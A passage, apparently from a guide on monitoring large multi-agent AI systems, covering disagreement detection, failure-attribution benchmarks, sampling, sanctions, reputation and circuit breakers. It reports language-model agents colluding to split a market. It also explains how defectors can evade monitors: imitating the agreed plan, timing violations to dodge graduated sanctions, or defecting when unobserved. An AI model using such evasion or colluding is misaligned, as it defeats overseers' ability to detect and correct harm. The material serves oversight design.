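Computation becomes a problem when a monitor has to infer what each agent is doing. If each agent's behaviour fits two possible plans, 20 agents have about a million combinations of plans, and each further agent doubles the number. Kaminka and Bowling, in *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents*, a paper from 2002, avoid this with an algorithm called YOYO, which detects disagreements in a team that is supposed to follow a common plan. It works as follows:

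1. The designer draws up a single chart of the team's possible plans, from general to specific, and notes which subteam may carry out each one.
2. For each observation of an agent, YOYO marks the plans in the chart as matching or not matching.
3. It extends these marks to related plans. A footballer who is attacking, for instance, must also be following the general plan "play".
4. If every plan that a team could be following has both marks, no common plan fits the observations, and YOYO reports a disagreement.

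In a simulated football match, for example, all players should stand still when the referee interrupts the game. If one player stands still while another runs towards the goal, the first fits the plan "interrupt" and the second fits "play", so neither plan is consistent with both players' behaviour.

Because YOYO considers only the possibilities in which the team agrees, its running time grows linearly with the number of agents. Kaminka and Bowling compared it with an earlier method that keeps a separate chart for each agent. With 3,000 agents, YOYO took less than half a second, while the earlier method took 400 to 650 seconds in the three test settings where behaviour was ambiguous. The trade-off is that YOYO cannot identify which agents disagree or how many, so the operator needs a slower method to find that out after an alarm.

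Kaminka and Bowling also reduced the number of agents that each team member has to watch. Kaminka and Tambe's guarantee required everyone to watch all the key agents, whose visible behaviour differs between two plans. Kaminka and Bowling proved that a non-key agent needs to watch only one key agent for each pair of plans that includes its own plan. The key agents still have to watch each other, and every pair of plans needs at least one key agent. Under these conditions, at least one agent notices each disagreement and none raises a false alarm.

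In a team of 1,000 agents with two plans and 20 key agents, the old rule requires 19,980 monitoring relationships and the new one requires 1,360. But if all 1,000 are key agents, both rules require every agent to monitor every other agent.

The remaining requirement is hard to meet. In thousands of situations from simulated football matches, players typically saw only two or three key teammates, and the conditions for guaranteed detection held without communication in only about 5% of cases. Kaminka and Bowling suspected that it would be enough for each key agent to watch, or be watched by, one other. This weaker condition would hold in over 70% of their cases, but they had not proved that it is enough.

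These guarantees fail when agents hide their plans. The theorem assumes that the monitor always considers the true plan as a possibility, but a defector can follow a plan that isn't in the chart. It can also imitate the agreed plan, which defeats YOYO as it did Kaminka and Tambe's method. Kaminka and Bowling note that any agent can become a key agent by reporting its state, but this helps only if the report is honest. The new rule is also more vulnerable to a dishonest key agent, because many teammates may be watching only that agent.

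Agents that don't share a goal may have no common plan to compare, but the method can still check facts they all need. Kaminka and Bowling note that their theorem applies to any feature on which agents should agree, including beliefs about the environment. In the fishery, a monitor could check whether all thousand agents are using the same figure for the fish stock, and so find a faulty gauge before it causes overfishing.

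### Reading a long record

A program can process a thousand catches almost instantly, but messages take longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on about 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One person spending a minute on each would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read them all once.

Tracing a failure to its cause takes longer than reading the log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts find the cause of failure in 184 logs from groups of language-model agents. The experts spent 84 hours in total, an average of 27 minutes per log, although many logs had ten steps or fewer. They were initially unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

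A language model reads faster, but the cost depends on how it reads the log. Zhang and colleagues compared giving a model the whole log at once with showing it one step at a time and asking after each step whether a mistake had occurred. The step-by-step method used about five times as many tokens, the pieces of text by which providers usually charge. If a model reread all earlier messages at every step, a record of 70,000 messages would require almost 2.5 billion message readings.

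### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Attribution means working out which agent, and which of its actions, caused a harmful outcome. Zhang and colleagues' annotated logs form a benchmark called Who&When. The correct answer for each log is the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Agent accuracy is the share of logs in which a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right step. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, agent accuracy is coarser because an agent may act many times, so a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step.

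With GPT-4o as the judge, reading the whole log gave the best agent accuracy, 53.5%, while going step by step gave the best step accuracy, 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the right step in about 12% of cases, averaged over the benchmark's two halves. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero for every method.

Incomplete logs are part of the difficulty. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures, because the logs contain agents' outputs but not their inputs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete records and a copy of each system that can be rerun.

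Newer methods also try to separate the original mistake from its consequences. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from the failed result to trace which agent used whose information. A language model then goes through those steps in order and notes where an error enters, is passed on or is corrected. A separate search looks for agents stuck in a loop. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model judges which correction would have prevented the failure, without rerunning the system. The method improved on the previous best step accuracy by 3.5 and 4.4 percentage points on the two halves of Who&When. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports higher accuracy after filtering out irrelevant parts of the record before the judge reads it.

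| Study | What the judge had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Outputs, whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Outputs, one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Complete records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | Filtered records | 72.3% | 50.0% |

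The studies used different models and settings, so the table is only a rough guide to progress. In the figures from Chen and colleagues, the judge also had the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy with complete records fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. The most informative comparison for an operator is within their study, where saving what each agent received raised step accuracy far more than rerunning the system did.

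Even the best result in the table is wrong about which agent caused the failure in more than a quarter of cases. Attributions are more useful when combined over many failures. In the logs from Magentic-One, a system of specialised agents, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual cases. An operator could use the combined attributions to decide which agent to examine or repair first, but not to justify penalising that agent for a particular failure.

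The right answer also depends on how responsibility is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. Under Who&When's definition, the responsible mistake is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the group could still have recovered until the checker failed. Under their rule, a monitor that overlooks a defection may be the responsible agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers failures from several perspectives and scores a judge's stated reasons and its suggestions for what the agent should have done.

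The fishery shows another limit of the decisive-error definition. Suppose each of the five agents takes 12 tons from the full lake instead of 10, so that the lake fails in the third round. The lake would still have failed in that round if any one of them had taken 10 tons throughout, so no agent made a decisive error, although all five broke the agreement.

These benchmarks also contain honest mistakes in groups that take turns. A defector in a group of a thousand would have more agents to hide among and a reason to make its record misleading. For violations of a written quota, the monitor should rely on individual catch records, which identify the agent directly.

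### Sampling, hierarchies and explanations on demand

An operator that cannot examine everything can check a random sample, divide the work among several levels of monitors, or question agents only after an alarm. The table applies these options to a thousand agents, one of which takes 2 tons too much every round.

| Method | Catch records or subtotals examined per round | Average time to an alarm | What it misses |
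|---|---|---|---|
| All individual catches | 1,000 | 5 rounds | Harm that arises only between agents |
| Random sample of 100 agents | 100 | 50 rounds | Brief deviations and most joint ones |
| Subtotals for 100 groups of ten | 100 | 38 rounds | Which member deviated, and catches that offset each other |
| Explanations after an alarm | As for the test that raises the alarm | As for that test, plus the time to answer | Anything that triggers no alarm |

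A monitor that checks one agent in ten each round takes ten times as long to detect a steady deviation as one that checks every agent, because it has a tenth of the evidence. If an agent uses up a shared resource in a single round, the monitor has a 10% chance of checking that agent then. The agents must not know in advance whom the monitor will check, or a defector can behave well only in the rounds when it is checked.

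Sampling is particularly weak against joint misconduct. If the monitor picks each agent independently with a 10% chance, it sees both members of a given pair in only 1% of rounds. It can do better by sampling whole conversations, including every participant's records. For the same amount of reading, it covers fewer conversations but sees each one in full.

In a hierarchy, each monitor might watch ten agents and each supervisor ten monitors, with one more supervisor at the top. A thousand agents would then need 111 monitors and supervisors. The speed of detection depends on what the lower levels report. If monitors report only the subtotal for their ten agents, detection takes 38 rounds. If each monitor runs a separate betting test for every agent and reports the largest product, detection takes 5 rounds, as before.

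Pairs of agents are again poorly covered. Only 4,500 of the 499,500 pairs share a first-level monitor, so for over 99% of pairs, no monitor sees both agents' full records. Grouping agents that often communicate would cover more of the pairs that matter. The operator could also reassign agents at random every round, but a given pair would then share a monitor only about once in 111 rounds.

Each level can also fail to pass on an alarm. If the monitors at each of the three levels recognise 90% of the real problems that reach them, only about 73% reach the operator. Adding a second monitor at each level helps less if both use the same model, because the second may repeat the first one's mistakes. Yang and colleagues point out that a shared model or prompt can make separate agents behave alike. They also warn that a monitor that sees the whole system concentrates sensitive information and control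 in one place, which makes a compromised supervisor at the top especially dangerous.

If a monitor asks for explanations only when behaviour looks suspicious, the amount it has to read is proportional to the number of suspicious cases. If a loose first test flags 1% of honest agents in each round, a thousand agents produce about ten explanations a round, which the monitor can check against the logs. An honest explanation also removes ambiguity about an agent's plan, as a status report does in Kaminka and Bowling's teams.

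If the monitor questions the two agents separately, the method can't detect that they overfish only in the same rounds, because each can truthfully say that it exceeds its quota in 5% of rounds, like every other agent. The monitor has to test the pair first and then ask both agents why their overcatches coincide.

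## Acting on an alarm without ending the cooperation

An alarm helps only if someone responds to it, but the wrong response can end cooperation sooner than a defector would. Suppose five agents each face a 1% risk of a false alarm in every round, and any alarm ends cooperation for good. The chance of at least one false alarm in a round is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, so cooperation lasts about 20 rounds on average even if nobody defects. With a thousand agents, cooperation would almost certainly end in the first round.

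A betting test limits the risk of a false alarm over the whole relationship, but only if the operator has estimated the accident rate correctly. The response to an alarm should therefore allow for the possibility that it is false.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are defecting, and a monitor flags 95% of defectors and 5% of honest agents. On average, it flags 59 agents, 9.5 defectors and 49.5 honest ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. An operator who excluded every flagged agent would remove about five honest agents for each defector.

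The monitor in this example is accurate, but honest agents outnumber defectors by 99 to 1. A second check with the same error rates would flag 9 of the defectors again and 2.5 of the honest agents, so 78% of the agents flagged twice would be defectors. A third check would raise that to 99%. These figures assume the checks make independent mistakes. Two detectors that read the same messages may both misjudge an agent with an unusual writing style, so the second check should use different evidence, such as catches or reruns.

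### What evidence each response needs

The operator can query the agent, warn it, limit its catch for a while, exclude it, or halt the whole system. If p is the probability that the agent is defecting, a harsher response is better than a milder one when

p × extra loss avoided > (1 − p) × extra loss to an honest agent.

The next table applies this rule to invented losses, in tons of fish. For each of the first four responses, the table gives the probability at which it becomes better than the response above it.

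| Response | Loss if the alarm is false | Loss avoided if it is right | Probability needed | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.25 | 5 | 5% | One flag from a detector |
| Warning | 1 | 10 | 13% | One flag from an accurate detector |
| Temporary limit | 6 | 30 | 20% | Two independent flags |
| Exclusion | 100 | 40 | 90% | Repeated overcatches in the records, and an explanation that failed its checks |
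| Halting the system for a round | 50 | 400 | 11%, for an imminent collapse | A rapidly falling stock |

With these figures, one flag (16%) justifies a warning, two (78%) justify a temporary limit, and three (99%) justify exclusion. Exclusion needs far more evidence than a limit because the limit already avoids most of the loss. Halting the system affects everyone, but it needs less certainty than exclusion because a collapse would do so much damage and the operator doesn't have to know who is responsible.

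Stopping the defector may not be enough to save the lake. If one agent takes 2 tons too much in each of the first two rounds, the stock falls to 88 tons. If the operator then stops the overfishing and all five agents take 10 tons each, the stock still falls to 76, 52 and then 4 tons, and the lake fails in round six instead of round five. If each agent instead took 7.6 tons in round three, the stock would recover fully. The group would give up 12 tons of catch once, and nobody would have to identify the defector first.

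### Forgiveness and graduated sanctions

A forgiving strategy sometimes continues to cooperate after a defection. Generous tit-for-tat, for example, copies the other agent's last move but ignores a defection with probability g. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, an agent that defects once gains 2 points, then loses 3 in the next round if the other agent retaliates. Defecting therefore brings no net gain as long as 3δ(1 − g) is at least 2. For δ = 0.95, g can be as high as about 30%.

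Under ordinary tit-for-tat, a mistake sets off a long cycle of retaliation. Even limited forgiveness ends it. If each agent forgives a defection with a probability (g) of 30%, the two retaliate 2.3 times between them on average and then cooperate again.

Graduated sanctions apply the same idea to penalties. They are the fifth of eight principles that Elinor Ostrom drew from communities that had successfully managed shared resources. As *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) summarises the principles, a sanction's severity should depend on how serious the violation is, and participants need an accessible way to resolve disputes. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) instead increases the sanction with the number of past deviations. It argues that this works better under noisy observation than grim trigger, where a single false positive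 can set off permanent punishment.

Suppose an overcatch brings in 10 extra tons, and honest agents have one by accident in 5% of rounds. A fixed penalty of 12 tons deters deliberate overfishing, but an honest agent loses an average of 0.6 tons a round to it. The penalty could instead depend on the agent's overcatches in the previous ten rounds, with no penalty if there were none, 4 tons if there was one, and 12 tons if there were two or more. An honest agent would then lose an average of 0.11 tons a round, while an agent that overfishes half the time would lose the full 12 tons almost every time it overfishes.

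Old violations have to expire. The penalty formula in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* counts every deviation since the start, so an honest agent that deviates by accident in 5% of rounds would have about five deviations after 100 rounds. Its penalties would keep rising although its behaviour hadn't changed.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested escalating sanctions on language-model agents. Two agents acted as competing firms, each deciding how much of two products to make. They could collude by taking one product each, which let them keep prices high. A program monitored their market shares and output for signs of collusion. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. Firms that stopped dividing the market could earn credits that reduced their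 fines, and warnings and suspensions eventually expired.

| Condition (90 runs each) | Severe collusion | Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50% | 3.1 |
| Written ban in the agents' instructions | 44% | 3.0 |
| Ladder of sanctions | 6% | 1.8 |

The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It refused 244 further requests for suspension because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough. Most of the enforcement therefore relied on steps the program could easily reverse.

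This experiment shows that language-model agents can respond to graduated penalties, but their cooperation was harmful and the penalties were meant to break it up. The figures don't show how often the program punished innocent firms, or whether a group with a useful agreement would have kept cooperating under the same penalties.

### When mild sanctions fail

A patient defector can exploit graduated sanctions. Under the ten-round rule above, an agent that deliberately overfishes every eleventh round is never penalised and gains 0.9 tons a round on average. The compliance test would need about 320 rounds to detect this pattern, even if the monitor were looking for exactly this rate.

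A sanction for overfishing, multiplied by its probability, must at least equal the gain. The same condition applies to penalties for false explanations, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also use it. If an overcatch gains 10 tons and leads to a sanction 20% of the time, the sanction must be at least 50 tons. A delayed sanction must be larger still. An agent with δ = 0.95 gives a loss 20 rounds away only 36% of its full weight, so the sanction would have to be about 140 tons. A lenient operator therefore needs either quick, reliable detection or large penalties for repeat offenders.

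The written ban had almost no effect on collusion, perhaps because it carried no penalty. Agents may also choose weak rules for themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents agreed on by discussion with rules that an outside program developed by trial and selection. In one public-goods game, the agents required each player to contribute at least 1% of their wealth and stated that any shortfall would be deducted automatically, but nothing in the simulation made the deductions. The outside program developed a rule that agents should spend one of their own tokens to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10. Based partly on a keyword search of the rules from 30 discussions, the paper concludes that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their members.

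Even a severe penalty can't deter an agent that won't remember it. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes graduated sanctions for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. The paper points out that some agents keep no memory between sessions, so its sanctions also restrict what an agent can do.

Such restrictions can work without any threat. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, one agent had power over a shared pool. When it could take everything left, groups of GPT-5 or Llama 3.3 70B agents exhausted the pool within two to four rounds. When that agent could take at most $30 a round, the GPT-5 pool lasted all 12 rounds and the Llama pool lasted more than three times as long as it had without the cap.

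A hard limit on catches lets the operator forgive first offences, because none of them can then do much damage. If the platform rejects any catch above 12 tons, the agent that overfishes every eleventh round gains 0.18 tons a round instead of 0.9.

### Letting the agents respond to each other

An operator can let agents avoid partners with bad reputations instead of imposing every sanction centrally. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu et al., 2025) presents a system for this called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner's reputation in words and scores it from −1 to 1. The agent then decides whether to stay connected to that partner, and can pass its opinion on to others as gossip.

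The main experiments used 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some instructed to be selfish and others to be cooperative. They played the prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, or invested money with one another. Each figure below is the cooperation rate in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
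| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| No reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, half the agents had cooperative instructions, yet cooperation fell to 9% without the reputation system and reached 93% with it. Most of the selfish agents must therefore have cooperated too, so the system did more than separate them from the cooperative agents. It worked about as well with Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gossip added little, and about 90% of it was positive in the energy-saving game, so an operator shouldn't rely on it to spread warnings.

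Tewolde and colleagues found much weaker effects of reputation in CoopEval. They gave the same six models four different ways to sustain cooperation:

- **Repetition:** the same partners meet again and remember the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but agents can see a new partner's recent history.
- **Mediation:** agents can let a mediator choose for them, using a published plan that depends on who else has delegated.
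- **Contracts:** agents agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does.

The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. Each model made more than 8,000 decisions. In the next table, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models with higher scores became more common.

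| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, with the history of earlier partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Several differences could explain why reputation did so much better in RepuNet than in CoopEval. RepuNet's agents could leave bad partners, while CoopEval assigned partners at random. RepuNet also turned past behaviour into a short judgement, whereas CoopEval's agents had to interpret the raw history. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts are easier for the models to understand, and cautions that CoopEval compares particular versions of each mechanism. A reputation system with an agreed norm for judging past behaviour might do better.

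How agents respond to a single defection matters to an operator at least as much as their average scores. In CoopEval's reputation games, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. If the operator publishes a false accusation, agents like these may punish an innocent agent, whose record then gets worse if it retaliates.

A contract can limit the damage from a false alarm. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose an agent that defects must transfer 3 points to the other agent. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2 points instead of 5, which is less than the 3 points from cooperating. If the platform wrongly penalises an honest agent in 5% of rounds, that agent loses an average of 0.15 points a round. The other agent receives those points, so the pair loses nothing, and neither has a reason to stop cooperating. The contract must be enforceable,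 and the agents must be able to transfer something they value.

### Pausing the whole system

When behaviour crosses a set threshold, the response could be a pause, like the trading halt of 2010, or, as Hammond and colleagues propose, a return to the agents' previous strategies. They also suggest restricting how often agents learn, how many interact, and whether they all update at the same time. Reverting to previous strategies would undo a gradual drift towards overfishing, but also useful changes, such as smaller catches after regrowth has slowed.

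The threshold determines how often honest agents have to stop fishing. In the fishery, one accidental overcatch of 10 tons leaves the lake at 80 tons in the next round. If fishing stops for a round whenever the stock is below 90 tons, each such accident triggers a pause. Five honest agents, each with a 5% chance of an accident per round of fishing, would then spend nearly a fifth of their rounds waiting.

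*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers with several levels to avoid stopping everything at once. The levels range from limits on particular agents to a pause of all non-essential activity, which ends only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. In the fishery, the first level could limit everyone to 6 tons each when the stock falls to 80 tons. The lake would refill in one round, and the total catch would drop by 20 tons, compared with 50 for a full pause. The operator could save the full pause for when the stock approaches 50 tons, because below that level a single round without fishing no longer refills the lake.

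Agents that expect a pause may rush to fish before it starts, as shoppers do in panic buying. A delay between an agent's decision and its effect can prevent this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such delays for markets, to give people and other agents time to respond. If the fishery's platform added up all requested catches before allowing any of them, it could reject a sudden attempt to take 60 tons.

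According to the same framework, when agents belong to several organisations, no single organisation controls the whole system. The owners therefore have to agree in advance on who can call a pause, what triggers it, and how it ends.

### How agents react to being controlled

Even a monitor that never raises a false alarm can reduce cooperation if the agents resent it. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) studied this in people. One participant could require a minimum performance from another, who then chose how much to do. Most people did less when the first participant imposed a minimum, and those who did less generally said they took it as a sign of distrust. Later experiments with similar designs have given mixed results, and some found only small effects.

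People who imposed control did not always end up worse off. A high minimum can raise contributions even if it discourages people, while a low one may signal distrust and guarantee very little. If someone would freely contribute 20 units but contributes only 12 under a minimum of 5, the minimum reduces the contribution by 8 units. A minimum of 25 would have increased it by 5.

This experiment restricted people's choices rather than just observing them, so its equivalent in the fishery is closer to a hard catch limit than to a log. A monitor could still have a similar effect if agents treat its limit as a target. If agents had been taking 8 tons out of caution and began taking 10 because the monitor flags only catches above 10, the record would show no violations, but the safety margin would be gone.

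The closest studies of language-model agents don't establish a comparable effect. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and others in which models acting as employers preferred enforceable contracts to trust-based arrangements. This concerns the choice to control others and doesn't show how agents react to being controlled. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) varies how strictly an agent's work is checked, but says it doesn't model how the agent might respond strategically to the checking policy.

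One result from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues is consistent with the human experiment. For pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents, the average collusion score rose from 2.9 without rules to 3.6 with the written ban. Each condition had only 15 runs, so the rise could be due to chance, and the average fell for several of the other pairs.

An operator can test whether announcing a monitor reduces agents' voluntary restraint by running the same group with no monitor, with a hidden monitor, and with an announced one. If restraint falls only in the third case, the announcement caused the drop. The monitor should only observe during the test, because any action it took could also change the agents' behaviour.

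### Testing the whole arrangement before use

The detector, the checks and the response can each work well alone and still fail together. An operator should therefore test them as one system, in a simulation with copies of the real agents, and plant the problems that it has to handle:

| What the operator plants | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Catches stay as high as they were without a monitor |
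| A defector | The monitor flags the right agent in time to save the lake |
| A shock, such as slower regrowth | Everyone's quota falls and nobody receives a sanction |
| A defector and a shock together | Quotas fall and only the defector receives a sanction |
| A false alarm against an honest agent | The agent regains good standing and cooperation recovers |

A test run with a planted false alarm is the most direct way to check whether the response does more harm than good. In the other runs, the defectors should range from blatant to patient, and some should know the monitor's thresholds. Hammond and colleagues also suggest situations in which an agent appears to be unobserved, to see whether it defects when it thinks it can get away with it.

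To show whether detection is fast enough, the operator should report the share of runs in which the response took effect before the lake collapsed. Average detection time over successful detections leaves out the runs in which the lake collapsed first, so it makes a slow monitor look better than it is.

Measuring the false alarm rate takes many runs. If 60 runs without a defector or shock produce no false alarm, the true rate could still be about 5% per run. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such runs with no false alarm. The operator should also fix all the settings before the final runs, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did, because settings chosen to suit one set of runs will perform better on those runs than on new ones.

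We can use the total catch to measure how much cooperation is preserved. Suppose a healthy group catches 600 tons in 12 rounds, and a group with a defector catches 248 tons if nobody responds. If the monitor and its response raise the catch with a defector to 500 tons, they recover 252 of the 352 tons the group would have lost, or 72%.

The same arrangement might reduce a healthy group's catch from 600 to 570 tons through false alarms and unnecessary limits. It then gains 252 tons in a run with a defector and loses 30 in a run without one, so it is worth using only if defectors appear in more than about 11% of runs. A lower rate would be enough if the operator could reduce the catch lost in responding to false alarms.
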